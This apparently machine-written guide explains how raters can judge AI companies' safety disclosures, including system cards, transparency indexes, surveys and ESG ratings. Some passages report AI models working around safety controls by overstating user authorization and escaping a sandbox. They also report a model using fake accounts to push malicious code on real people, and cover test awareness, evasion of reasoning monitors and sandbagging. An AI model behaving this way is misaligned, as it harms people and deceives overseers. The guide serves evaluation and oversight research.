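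The evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy are the most useful part for a rater who has already read that policy, because the rater can compare what Anthropic promised with its account of what it did. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, the threshold for meaningfully helping someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. It then released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable.

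The alignment assessment, which covers whether the model does what its developer and users intend, includes several unflattering admissions. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases of the model working around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. A rater who simply subtracts points for incidents will penalize the company that monitors most closely and publishes most. A rater can avoid this by scoring the monitoring and the model's behavior separately.

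### How to judge a reported test

One exercise in the November card shows what a reader needs to know about a test. Teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on a research scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

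The task was to produce a report, so the exercise mainly measured planning and analysis. A good plan may still fail in a laboratory. The comparison with humans is based on the graders' estimates and the participants' opinions. A trial in which similar teams did the same work without the model would be stronger evidence.

Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's full ability. The teams had significant operational problems, some of which came from Anthropic's products and tools and not necessarily from the model. A group with better tools might have got the model to do more.

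The most serious gap is the lack of a stated threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model remains below CB-2 but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have put it above. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether a feasibility score of 5 would have changed Anthropic's decision.

Anthropic is more specific about the pace of AI research. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cites this estimate in disputing Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold. The two sides may be measuring acceleration differently, but they have a specific figure to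 dispute.

A reader also needs to know who ran each test and what information they had. Anthropic states in its September card that it ran most of the evaluations itself, and that the findings from METR's external testing were consistent with its own assessment of automated AI research. METR (2026) says it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. It drafted the summary for the card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR's findings are useful evidence, but a rater shouldn't count them as fully independent confirmation, because much of the data came from Anthropic.

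Outside testers can also lack tests that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not use the results to set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

Sometimes the version tested is not the version released. METR (2026) made the observations in the Mythos 5.2 card on September 23, using an early snapshot of the model, and published them about seven weeks later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with the separate filters around the model switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening meant to stop biological misuse. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused every request. A rater who saw only the final result would not know that OpenAI had fixed a weakness in the earlier variant.

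### Stein-Perlman's criticism, and the cards since

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seldom explained why their test results indicated safety. OpenAI's report on its o3 model is a clear case. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have crossed its High threshold. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI considered one close to saturated, meaning that scores were nearing the maximum and were no longer useful for comparing models. On the other three, o3 equalled or substantially outperformed human experts.

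Someone who saw only those scores might well conclude that o3 was dangerous. OpenAI concluded that o3 had not crossed the threshold, but did not explain why or say what result would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI may have been right, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than guiding a novice through it. But a rater cannot give the company credit for that argument, because the company did not make it.

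Stein-Perlman also thought that poor elicitation was making models look weaker than they were. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman said that Meta's model wasn't dangerous, but that the company's tests had not shown this.

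The number of attempts matters so much because each one is another chance to succeed. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An attacker who can recognise a working answer needs only one, so a single-attempt score may be accurate and still understate the danger.

The companies have some possible defenses. Anthropic had pointed out in its own report that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, which were much higher on one shared set of tasks. Stein-Perlman suspected weaker elicitation and acknowledged that there might be a good reason for it, but wanted Anthropic to explain what it was. Companies can also defend some secrecy, because a detailed account of what a model cannot yet do for someone making a weapon could itself be dangerous. This is a better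 reason to withhold some test questions than to withhold the score that would trigger safeguards.

Stein-Perlman's evidence is also uneven. Readers can easily confirm that the explanations are missing from the reports, but Stein-Perlman admits to picking out bad examples of elicitation because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison.

Cards have since improved in some of these respects. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the tests that inform a threshold decision in their own sections, apart from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results the decision rests on. The conclusions have changed too. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's judgment that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement. Once a company concedes that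 a model has a dangerous ability, a rater can concentrate on the safeguards instead of on evidence that the ability is absent.

Saturated tests are still a problem. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic had called one biology test too saturated to rule out danger in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then used it for Claude 4 without repeating the warning. Anthropic was more open in September 2026, when it reported that a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards had scored within the range for its second tier of harmful manipulation, in a test of running covert influence campaigns. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated. That is reasonable, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the result. But the model reached the range that was supposed to indicate the danger, so a rater should record the question as open, not as a pass.

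Reporting standards could help raters score such details consistently. STREAM, a 2025 standard, sets out what companies should disclose about benchmark tests for chemical and biological risks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from that spring with STREAM's criteria. *Audit Cards* (2025) covers evaluations more generally and proposes that reports include six kinds of context: who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how the work was reviewed. It found that most of the reports it analysed left out crucial information, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access to the model. METR's account of its work on Mythos 5.1 includes several of these details.

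A rater could turn such standards into indicators that give partial credit. OpenAI's report on its biology tests for o3, for example, would earn some credit for the tasks and the human comparison but none for explaining the threshold. The same report would get full marks on a yes/no indicator for publishing tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Late, thin and missing cards

Four releases in 2025 gave raters different problems. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 but published no model card until mid-April because, it said, the release was experimental. Meta released Llama 4 in April with a model card but no detailed technical report like Llama 3's, and it described its tests for dangerous capabilities without giving scores. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published its card on August 20. OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

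Google's and OpenAI's explanations both depend on definitions that the companies control. A company can delay or avoid publishing a card for a product the public is already using by calling the release experimental or the model less than frontier. A rater can guard against this by deciding for itself what counts as a release and recording the dates of the release and the card. A late card may deserve full marks for disclosure, because the company did publish the information, but it deserves less credit for safety practice, because outsiders could not examine the tests before people began to rely on the model.

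Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card on November 17, the day it released the model. But thin or missing evidence is still a problem, as in FLI's summer 2026 entries for Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Mistral.

System cards go out of date quickly, even when they are published on time. FLI's evidence window closed six days before Anthropic published its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, so the summer grades are based on the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic has issued at least four more cards since.

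Companies also revise cards after publication. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally gave the risk from misalignment as "low", which the company later corrected to "very low". In September it raised its estimate to "low" for Mythos 5.1. A rater who had saved only the uncorrected June version would see "low" in both cards and miss the increase.

### When the model recognises the test

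Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk because of an incident that happened after the June card came out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as an exercise. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one of these runs, in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

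Researchers at the Institute then recreated the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

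People usually worry about the opposite error, in which a model recognizes a test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. For the November card, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during an automated audit of its behavior. An AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or higher meant the signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

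The problem, cheema argues, is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A simple calculation shows how such an estimate could affect a score. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of all transcripts, that awareness prevents every lapse in 43% of them, and that it would otherwise have misbehaved equally often in both groups. The rate without awareness would then be 1% divided by 0.57, or about 1.75%. That correction is modest, but it rests on the generous assumption that the two groups would have had equal rates. The scenarios that most resemble a test may be the ones designed to provoke serious misconduct, in which case the true rate could be much higher.

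Other findings from late 2026 support this conclusion. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is consistent with Anthropic's 43%, since a model can suspect a test without changing its behavior. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

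Capability results are open to a similar doubt, because a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances. Mowshowitz still worries about it with GPT-6.2, whose scores on some biology tests fell slightly. If sandbagging occurred, a company might set its safeguards too low, and a rater who trusted the card would reward the company for following its framework.

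Researchers disagree about how much weight to give bad behavior in artificial situations. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, complains that most papers on AI scheming "interpret cherry-picked results" to show dangerous tendencies. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The July incident strengthens their case because the model was wrong about what was simulated, and real people bore the consequences.

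A rater can reasonably give more weight to misconduct in a test than to a clean result, which might reflect either good training or the model's awareness of being tested. The same ambiguity affects comparisons between successive cards. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and the Institute investigated the incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagree over whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Until the cause is known, a rater should be cautious about raising a company's score for it. Anthropic's 43% shouldn't lower its score relative to companies that publish no such figure, since their models may be just as aware of being tested.

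## What changes when raters ask the companies for answers?

A company decides what goes into its system cards and safety framework. When a rater asks for a company submission, the rater chooses the questions, but the company still chooses whether to answer and what to say. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) shows most clearly what difference this makes, because its team searched for public information in 2023, relied on reports that the companies wrote in 2024, and combined the two methods in 2025.

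### Three editions of the transparency index

Each edition scores developers on 100 yes/no indicators, worth one point each, using a single flagship model per developer. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern what goes into the model, such as data, labor and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and release. The other 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as usage rules and incident reports.

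| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the evidence | FMTI's team | The developers | Seven developers; FMTI's team for the other six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest | Meta, 54 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (joint developers), 85 | IBM, 95 |
| Lowest | Amazon, 12 | Adept, 33 | Midjourney and xAI, 14 |

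*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for asking companies to write reports. A search can miss information scattered across the internet, and scorers may have to guess whether an indirect passage satisfies an indicator. The researchers also wanted to reduce their workload and give companies a chance to publish more. Fourteen of the 19 developers they contacted agreed to write reports.

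All 14 companies disclosed something new. On average, the new information covered 16.6 indicators and added 14.2 points to a company's score. Without it, the average score would have been about 44, so roughly two-thirds of the rise from 37 to 58 came from information companies released during the exercise. The rest could reflect the different set of companies, newer models, or documents the team had overlooked in 2023.

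Some of this information was substantial. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2. OpenAI added only that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-generated text because the tool was inaccurate. Much of the improvement in disclosure about the people who write or label training data came from companies stating that they used no outside workers, which counts as disclosure but is easy for a company with nothing to report.

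In 2025 the team contacted 23 developers, and only seven agreed to write reports. They were IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, according to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which houses the index (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The team compiled reports on six others it considered too important to omit (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), using an AI agent to help with the search. The remaining ten received no score. Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and Cohere were among those that declined. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers. That last excuse is hard to accept, since the three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 (66), all sell mainly to businesses.

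Two members of the team scored every indicator independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They then sent draft scores to all 13 companies, including those that had not written a report. Companies had a week to respond, and many then exchanged emails and met with the team. Wan and colleagues report that, on average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 gained the most, at 19 points. The average gain was nearly a quarter of the final average score of 40.69, though a few of the score changes came from the team making its own scoring consistent.

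When a company points out a passage the team had missed, its score becomes more accurate, but a point gained by rewording an answer may show only that the company has learned what the scorers want. The team encouraged some of this learning by including sample answers in its template for the first time in 2025, and almost all of IBM's disclosures follow their format. But IBM also supplied substantive facts, such as an estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data. Writer was the only other company to give a cost. Stanford CRFM and its parent institute have partnerships with both IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues say these did not affect the results, and Google's score of 41 gives no sign of favoritism.

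### How much the fall in 2025 can show

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the summary page for the latest edition, lists "Companies score worse this year" as its first finding. The average score did fall, but the companies and questions also changed between editions. Holding some of these differences constant makes the fall considerably smaller.

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
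|---|---|---|---|
| All those scored in each year | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

About 11 points of the 17-point fall come from the change in which developers were rated. The five that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Most of the remaining fall comes from Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the team to write them in 2025.

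The average score of the seven companies that wrote reports both times hardly changed, because two large gains offset five losses. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16. The other five fell by an average of 12 points, including Meta, which fell 29, and OpenAI, which fell 14.

Even these comparisons use two different tests. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. The team had revised, split or merged the others, and it deliberately made several stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained into the model, so a company with equally detailed documents could lose the point. Other changes helped companies, which now had to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data and could earn some points by explaining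 that a supplier held the information. The net effect on scores is unknown, though the team said it aimed to set a higher standard.

The 2024 average was probably also higher than it would have been for the whole industry, since it covered only developers that volunteered. The five that did not take part included xAI, which scored 14 in 2025. If all five had scored 20, the 2024 average would have been 48.

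Individual disclosures are better evidence of declining openness. In 2024 AI21 stated that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. In 2025 neither company gave the equivalent information. Meta had described the kinds of requests that Llama 2 should refuse, but published no similar account for Llama 4. These are different models, and a company may have had new reasons for secrecy, but the questions were essentially the same and the companies no longer answered them. It is fair to conclude that several prominent developers became less open about their flagship models, although the 17-point fall doesn't measure how much less open they became.

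Stanford CRFM's pages for the index list no edition after December 2025. Wan and colleagues expect developers to be more open about training data in the 2026 edition, because the European Union's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of that data. If the team keeps most of the 2025 indicators, comparing 2026 with 2025 will be much easier than comparing 2025 with 2024.

### Greater openness or greater effort

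In 2025 the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. Effort could explain the gap, since a company knows where its information is and can publish facts that no search would find. Alternatively, companies that agree to write reports may already be more open, and would score higher no matter who wrote them. Investors have reason to care which explanation is right, because a gap due to effort would be weak evidence of how a company behaves when no rater is asking.

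Three companies submitted reports in 2024 on the same models that the team had scored from public sources in 2023. AI21's score rose from 25 to 75, Meta's from 54 to 60, and OpenAI's from 48 to 49. AI21's result shows that a search can greatly underestimate what a company is willing to disclose, though a request alone may add almost nothing, as with OpenAI.

The 2025 results also suggest that asking companies brings out unpublished facts. On 59% of the indicators about what goes into a model, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points, compared with 17% of indicators about the model itself and 22% of those about its use. This would explain the higher first figure, since a search is unlikely to turn up an organisation chart or the cost of training.

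To test the other explanation, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as open model weights or a change log, which the team could have found without help. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six and the others 3.5, a gap of about 18 percentage points, compared with 29 on the whole index. If the six indicators were typical, greater openness would explain more than half of the overall gap. But there are only six indicators, and every company satisfied two of them.

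The 2024 edition provides a separate estimate because the team recorded which points came from new information. Those 14 points are about half the 2025 gap. The two estimates suggest that openness and effort both matter, but they use different indicators and partly different companies, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

Anthropic does not fit neatly into either group. It left the team to compile its 2025 report and still scored 46, more than Google, Amazon, OpenAI or Meta, all of which wrote their own. (Wan and colleagues also print 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.) Anthropic did, however, respond extensively to its draft scores later. Google used much of its report to decline to answer. On 30 indicators it acknowledged that it does not publish the information, sometimes giving a specific reason, such as that figures on computing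 power could help competitors work out its methods.

The team could separate the two explanations by also running its own search on the companies that write reports and publishing both scores. The difference between the scores would show what each company added when asked.

### The Future of Life Institute's survey

FLI uses a survey to fill gaps in public material. On April 20 it sent companies 34 questions for its summer 2026 index. Sixteen were about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about the use of models inside the company, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Most were multiple choice, and companies could skip any of them. FLI told companies not to share anything confidential, because it planned to publish the answers in full. The survey therefore leaves out what a company wants to keep secret, but readers can see the same answers as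 the reviewers.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai responded, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This was the first time xAI had failed to submit answers since the index's first edition.

Many answers link to pages that the companies had already published. The more useful ones cover what a rater would struggle to learn from a framework or a system card. For example, FLI asked how far each company had put its safety framework into practice. Google DeepMind answered that its framework was fully implemented, Anthropic and Meta that theirs were substantially implemented, and OpenAI that implementation was in progress. Z.ai had not published a framework. The differences between these answers may reflect candor as much as practice. Anthropic and Meta did not list the missing elements, although the question asked them to.

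Google DeepMind also told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety evaluations and release, and acknowledged that the model card summary had not mentioned them. Yet it chose the option for having described all further changes in the documentation, explaining that it considered the earlier Gemini 3 Pro its last "new" flagship for this purpose. A rater who recorded only the multiple-choice answer would have missed this admission. The institute's published table repeats this text under OpenAI's name, evidently by mistake, so readers can't tell what OpenAI answered.

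Other answers help a rater interpret outside testing. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release. OpenAI listed the US and UK government testing institutes and METR as evaluators with no financial ties to it. The list leaves out Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, which also tested OpenAI's model. Google DeepMind said it pays its testers but that the payments don't depend on their conclusions. OpenAI also said it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside authority if a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Companies have little reason to invent answers like these, because the answers don't make them look especially good.

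Favorable answers need more caution. FLI asked companies which of five kinds of concern their whistleblowing policies cover. Meta, which keeps its full policy private, selected all five. OpenAI, whose policy is public, selected four, leaving out misleading communications about AI capabilities. A rater who only counted selections would rank Meta's policy above OpenAI's, even though outsiders can't check Meta's.

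Z.ai selected every emergency preparedness measure on FLI's list, including a live drill within the past year and a 24-hour duty roster, but attached no supporting document to that answer. FLI credits the company with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", which may be accurate, though the survey answer alone doesn't establish it. Z.ai also said that it had an internal plan for keeping highly advanced AI controllable, and that it hadn't published the plan because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained. Outsiders can't assess the plan's quality or confirm that it exists.

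FLI sets no fixed penalty for not answering its survey. Answering is one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain, so a company that doesn't answer can lose credit there, and reviewers also have less evidence about it in other domains. If a reviewer weighed the ten indicators equally, getting an A instead of an F for responding would change the overall score by about 0.07 points. That is small, but Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so their order could depend on which of them answered.

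The five companies that responded to the survey took the top five places, averaging 1.83, while the other four averaged 0.58. As with FMTI, the gap could exist because the companies that responded are safer or more open, because raters had better evidence about them, or both. The published averages don't show how much the survey contributed.

### Voluntary reports to the G7 and the value of taking part

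Companies can also answer questions from governments. The Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative of the G7 group of large democracies, has a voluntary framework for companies to report on their safety and governance. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiled these disclosures in a September 2025 report, which FLI describes as one of the first comparative views of companies' governance and risk management.

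FLI's indicator on the process tracks whether a company submitted a report. Four other indicators in the Information Sharing domain also concern participation or endorsement: FLI's survey, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the Seoul pledge, and a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Together, these five make up half of the domain's indicators. This is reasonable in a measure of cooperation, but a rater who wants to know how a company manages risk has to read what it submitted.

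Asking is most useful when only the company has the information. Wang, Huang and colleagues found that, at the end of 2024, most signatories of the White House commitments had published nothing about how they protected model weights. In the 2025 FMTI, eight of 13 companies disclosed enough about this to earn a point, which Wan and colleagues attribute to new disclosures that the index prompted. Even Google and Anthropic, which cite security when withholding other information, answered this question adequately. The two studies cover different companies and apply different standards, but the comparison suggests that some of the earlier silence was not a deliberate choice.

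Information that only the company has is the hardest to check. An outsider can't readily confirm IBM's $10 million or Z.ai's emergency drill. Publishing the answers provides some protection, because an employee or a regulator may recognise a false one, but only if the answer is specific enough to be false. Raters should therefore give more credit for a figure, a date or a document than for a selected option.

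Selective participation is easier to deal with. A rater can search for evidence on companies that refuse to answer, as FMTI's team did for six developers in 2025. The team left out others, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, so those companies could refuse without risking a low score, while xAI received a 14. If a rater searched for evidence on every company it wanted to compare, it could publish one score for the public evidence and another that added the company's submission. Readers could then compare all the companies on the first score, and companies that supplied new information would still receive credit for it in the second.

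## What do sustainability reports, human rights policies and securities filings add?

Raters use some documents that companies write for people who may have no particular interest in AI. Sustainability reports and human rights policies are for the public and for investors with social or environmental concerns, while securities filings are for people deciding whether to buy the company's shares. These documents cover subjects that system cards mostly leave out, including privacy, electricity use and who controls the company. But they usually describe a whole corporation, so a rater has to work out how much of their content concerns AI.

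### Human rights policies and impact assessments

Ranking Digital Rights' *The 2025 RDR Index* (2025) covers 14 companies and 43 of their services, including YouTube, WeChat and Siri. It includes Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft came first with 50%, the same score as in 2022, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025).

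The AI criteria mostly concern algorithms and personal data. Access Now, a digital rights group, used the results to write a recommendation for each company. For example, it asked Apple to publish its policies on developing algorithms, and TikTok to let users decide whether it may train models on their data. By October 20, 2025, only Meta and Microsoft had replied.

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent improved the most, and Ranking Digital Rights found much of the new information in their ESG reports. The World Benchmarking Alliance attributes the improvements to a regulatory crackdown in China and pressure from international investors. All three companies still disclosed nothing about government demands to restrict content or hand over user data. Their higher scores are good evidence that they now publish more about their governance, but weaker evidence that their users are better protected.

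Old documents counted against some companies. Microsoft had not updated its report on its most serious human rights issues since 2017, and Meta's last civil rights audit was from 2020. X published a transparency report in September 2024, its first since 2021, but too late to be used as evidence for the index. X fell from first place, which it had held as Twitter, to seventh. The late report may have contributed, though X had also deleted many older reports and disbanded its human rights team.

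Rankings also depend on whether a rater scores services or companies. On freedom of expression, TikTok ranked second to YouTube among services, but its parent ByteDance ranked first among companies, presumably because Alphabet, which owns YouTube, publishes less about its other services than about YouTube.

The World Benchmarking Alliance looks at a wider group of 200 technology companies, including chipmakers and telephone operators. It checks whether a company has published AI principles, whether those principles include human rights, whether the company has committed to a regional or international AI framework, and whether it explains who oversees AI internally. The most demanding criterion concerns human rights impact assessments, which are studies of who a product could harm, how, and what the company should do about it. The Alliance gives the results in *Tech sector progress on AI accountability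 threatens to stall*.

| What the company had published | Companies, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| AI principles | 77 |
| AI principles that include respect for human rights | 41 |
| A commitment to a regional or international AI framework | 38 |
| An explanation of its internal AI governance | 24 |
| Evidence of comprehensive human rights impact assessments of its AI | 0 |

All 200 companies scored zero partly because the standard is strict. The Alliance wants to see what an assessment covered, which groups of people and AI functions it considered, and what it found, for the systems a company buys or uses as well as those it develops. Microsoft came closest, with an assessment it had commissioned of technology licensed to law enforcement agencies. Other companies said they carried out assessments but published few details. They have a reason to withhold them, since a document listing the people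 a product might harm could help somebody sue. The scores therefore show that the public cannot check these assessments, but not how many companies do them privately. The indicator also cannot help an investor choose between the companies, since they all score the same.

This result is compatible with Ranking Digital Rights' finding that the three Chinese companies regularly assess how government rules affect users' rights, because a company can study one source of harm thoroughly and never examine its AI products. In July 2026 the World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) repeated the finding and called for companies to be required to carry out such assessments.

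The Alliance is also worried that fewer companies are publishing AI principles for the first time, with nine in 2025 against 19 in 2024. Some slowing is natural because fewer companies are left without principles. If the Alliance assessed the same 200 companies throughout and none withdrew its principles, 151 lacked them at the start of 2024 and 132 at the start of 2025. About 13% of those without principles published them in 2024, and about 7% in 2025. The smaller pool therefore doesn't fully explain the slowdown, although the most willing companies may have published first.

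A general human rights policy can stay the same while a company changes its rules on AI. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index methodology* describes a review of public statements by 54 large US companies in technology and four other industries. Their core human rights commitments hardly changed in 2025, but some of the companies changed their policies on AI and content moderation. A rater who scored only the core commitments would have missed those policy changes.

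Human rights reviews can also lead to action. Microsoft told Access Now that it had examined whether its products supported mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. It published findings and acted on them, which Access Now called a first in the sector. Such a document is more useful to a rater than a statement of principles because it describes a particular use of the technology and what the company did in response.

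### How ESG raters treat AI

The largest ESG raters ask quite different questions about AI. MSCI's ratings are opinions on how well companies manage financially relevant risks. MSCI (2024) divides these risks into 33 key issues, none of them named for AI, though Privacy & Data Security is relevant to companies that train models on personal data. For each issue, MSCI estimates a company's exposure to the risk and its management of it, both on a scale from 0 to 10, and combines them as follows:

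Key issue score = 7 − (exposure − management)

MSCI never counts exposure as less than 2. A company with an exposure of 8 and a management score of 6 scores 5, while a company with the same management score but an exposure of 4 scores 9. Controversies can take up to five points off the management score.

The management score comes mainly from the company's own disclosures. MSCI gives 11 examples of the inputs, such as security certificates, staff training and how often the company audits its systems. None mentions AI, though the list is not exhaustive. One input is whether the company obtains consent before passing personal data to third parties for other purposes. A company that trains its own model on its users' messages may not pass any data to a third party, so this input could miss the practice that Ranking Digital Rights criticises.

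That document dates from March 2024. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026) lists the changes in version 5.0 of the model, which took effect on March 23, 2026. The listed changes include no new issue for AI, but MSCI added some indicators that are not named there. MSCI lets companies check the data behind their ratings, though its *Procedures of engagement with rated items* states that MSCI makes no site visits.

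Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Ratings* (2024) measure how far ESG problems threaten a company's economic value. Lower scores are better, and a score of 40 or more means severe risk. According to Sustainalytics' *Information Center for Issuers* (2025), analysts use 70 to 90 indicators for a larger company, covering its policies, programmes, performance figures and controversies. Companies can correct errors in a draft, but Sustainalytics holds any new documents sent after that stage until the next full update.

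The guide does not mention AI, but Sustainalytics' analysts do write about it. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Reality* (Felleca, Bird and Rojas, 2026) discusses data centres' emissions and water use, job losses, and compliance with the European Union's AI Act. It treats these mainly as threats to companies, through fines, lawsuits, opposition from local residents or loss of investors' confidence. Harm to other people counts to the extent that it could cost the company money. This is a reasonable way to advise investors, but a low-risk score should not reassure somebody worried about the harm itself.

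S&P Global sends companies a questionnaire, the Corporate Sustainability Assessment, and combines their answers with public information. It says it considers companies' effects on society and the environment as well as their finances. In 2024 it asked two voluntary questions about AI. *AI adoption is soaring but few companies are measuring its impact*, by Hüsing and Almtoft, reports that 36% of the companies that answered the governance question had an AI policy, either standalone or part of another policy. Only 1,249 of about 13,000 companies answered that question, so the share among all of them could be very different. A policy counted if it covered at least one of four subjects: privacy, cybersecurity, bias and the labelling of AI-generated content.

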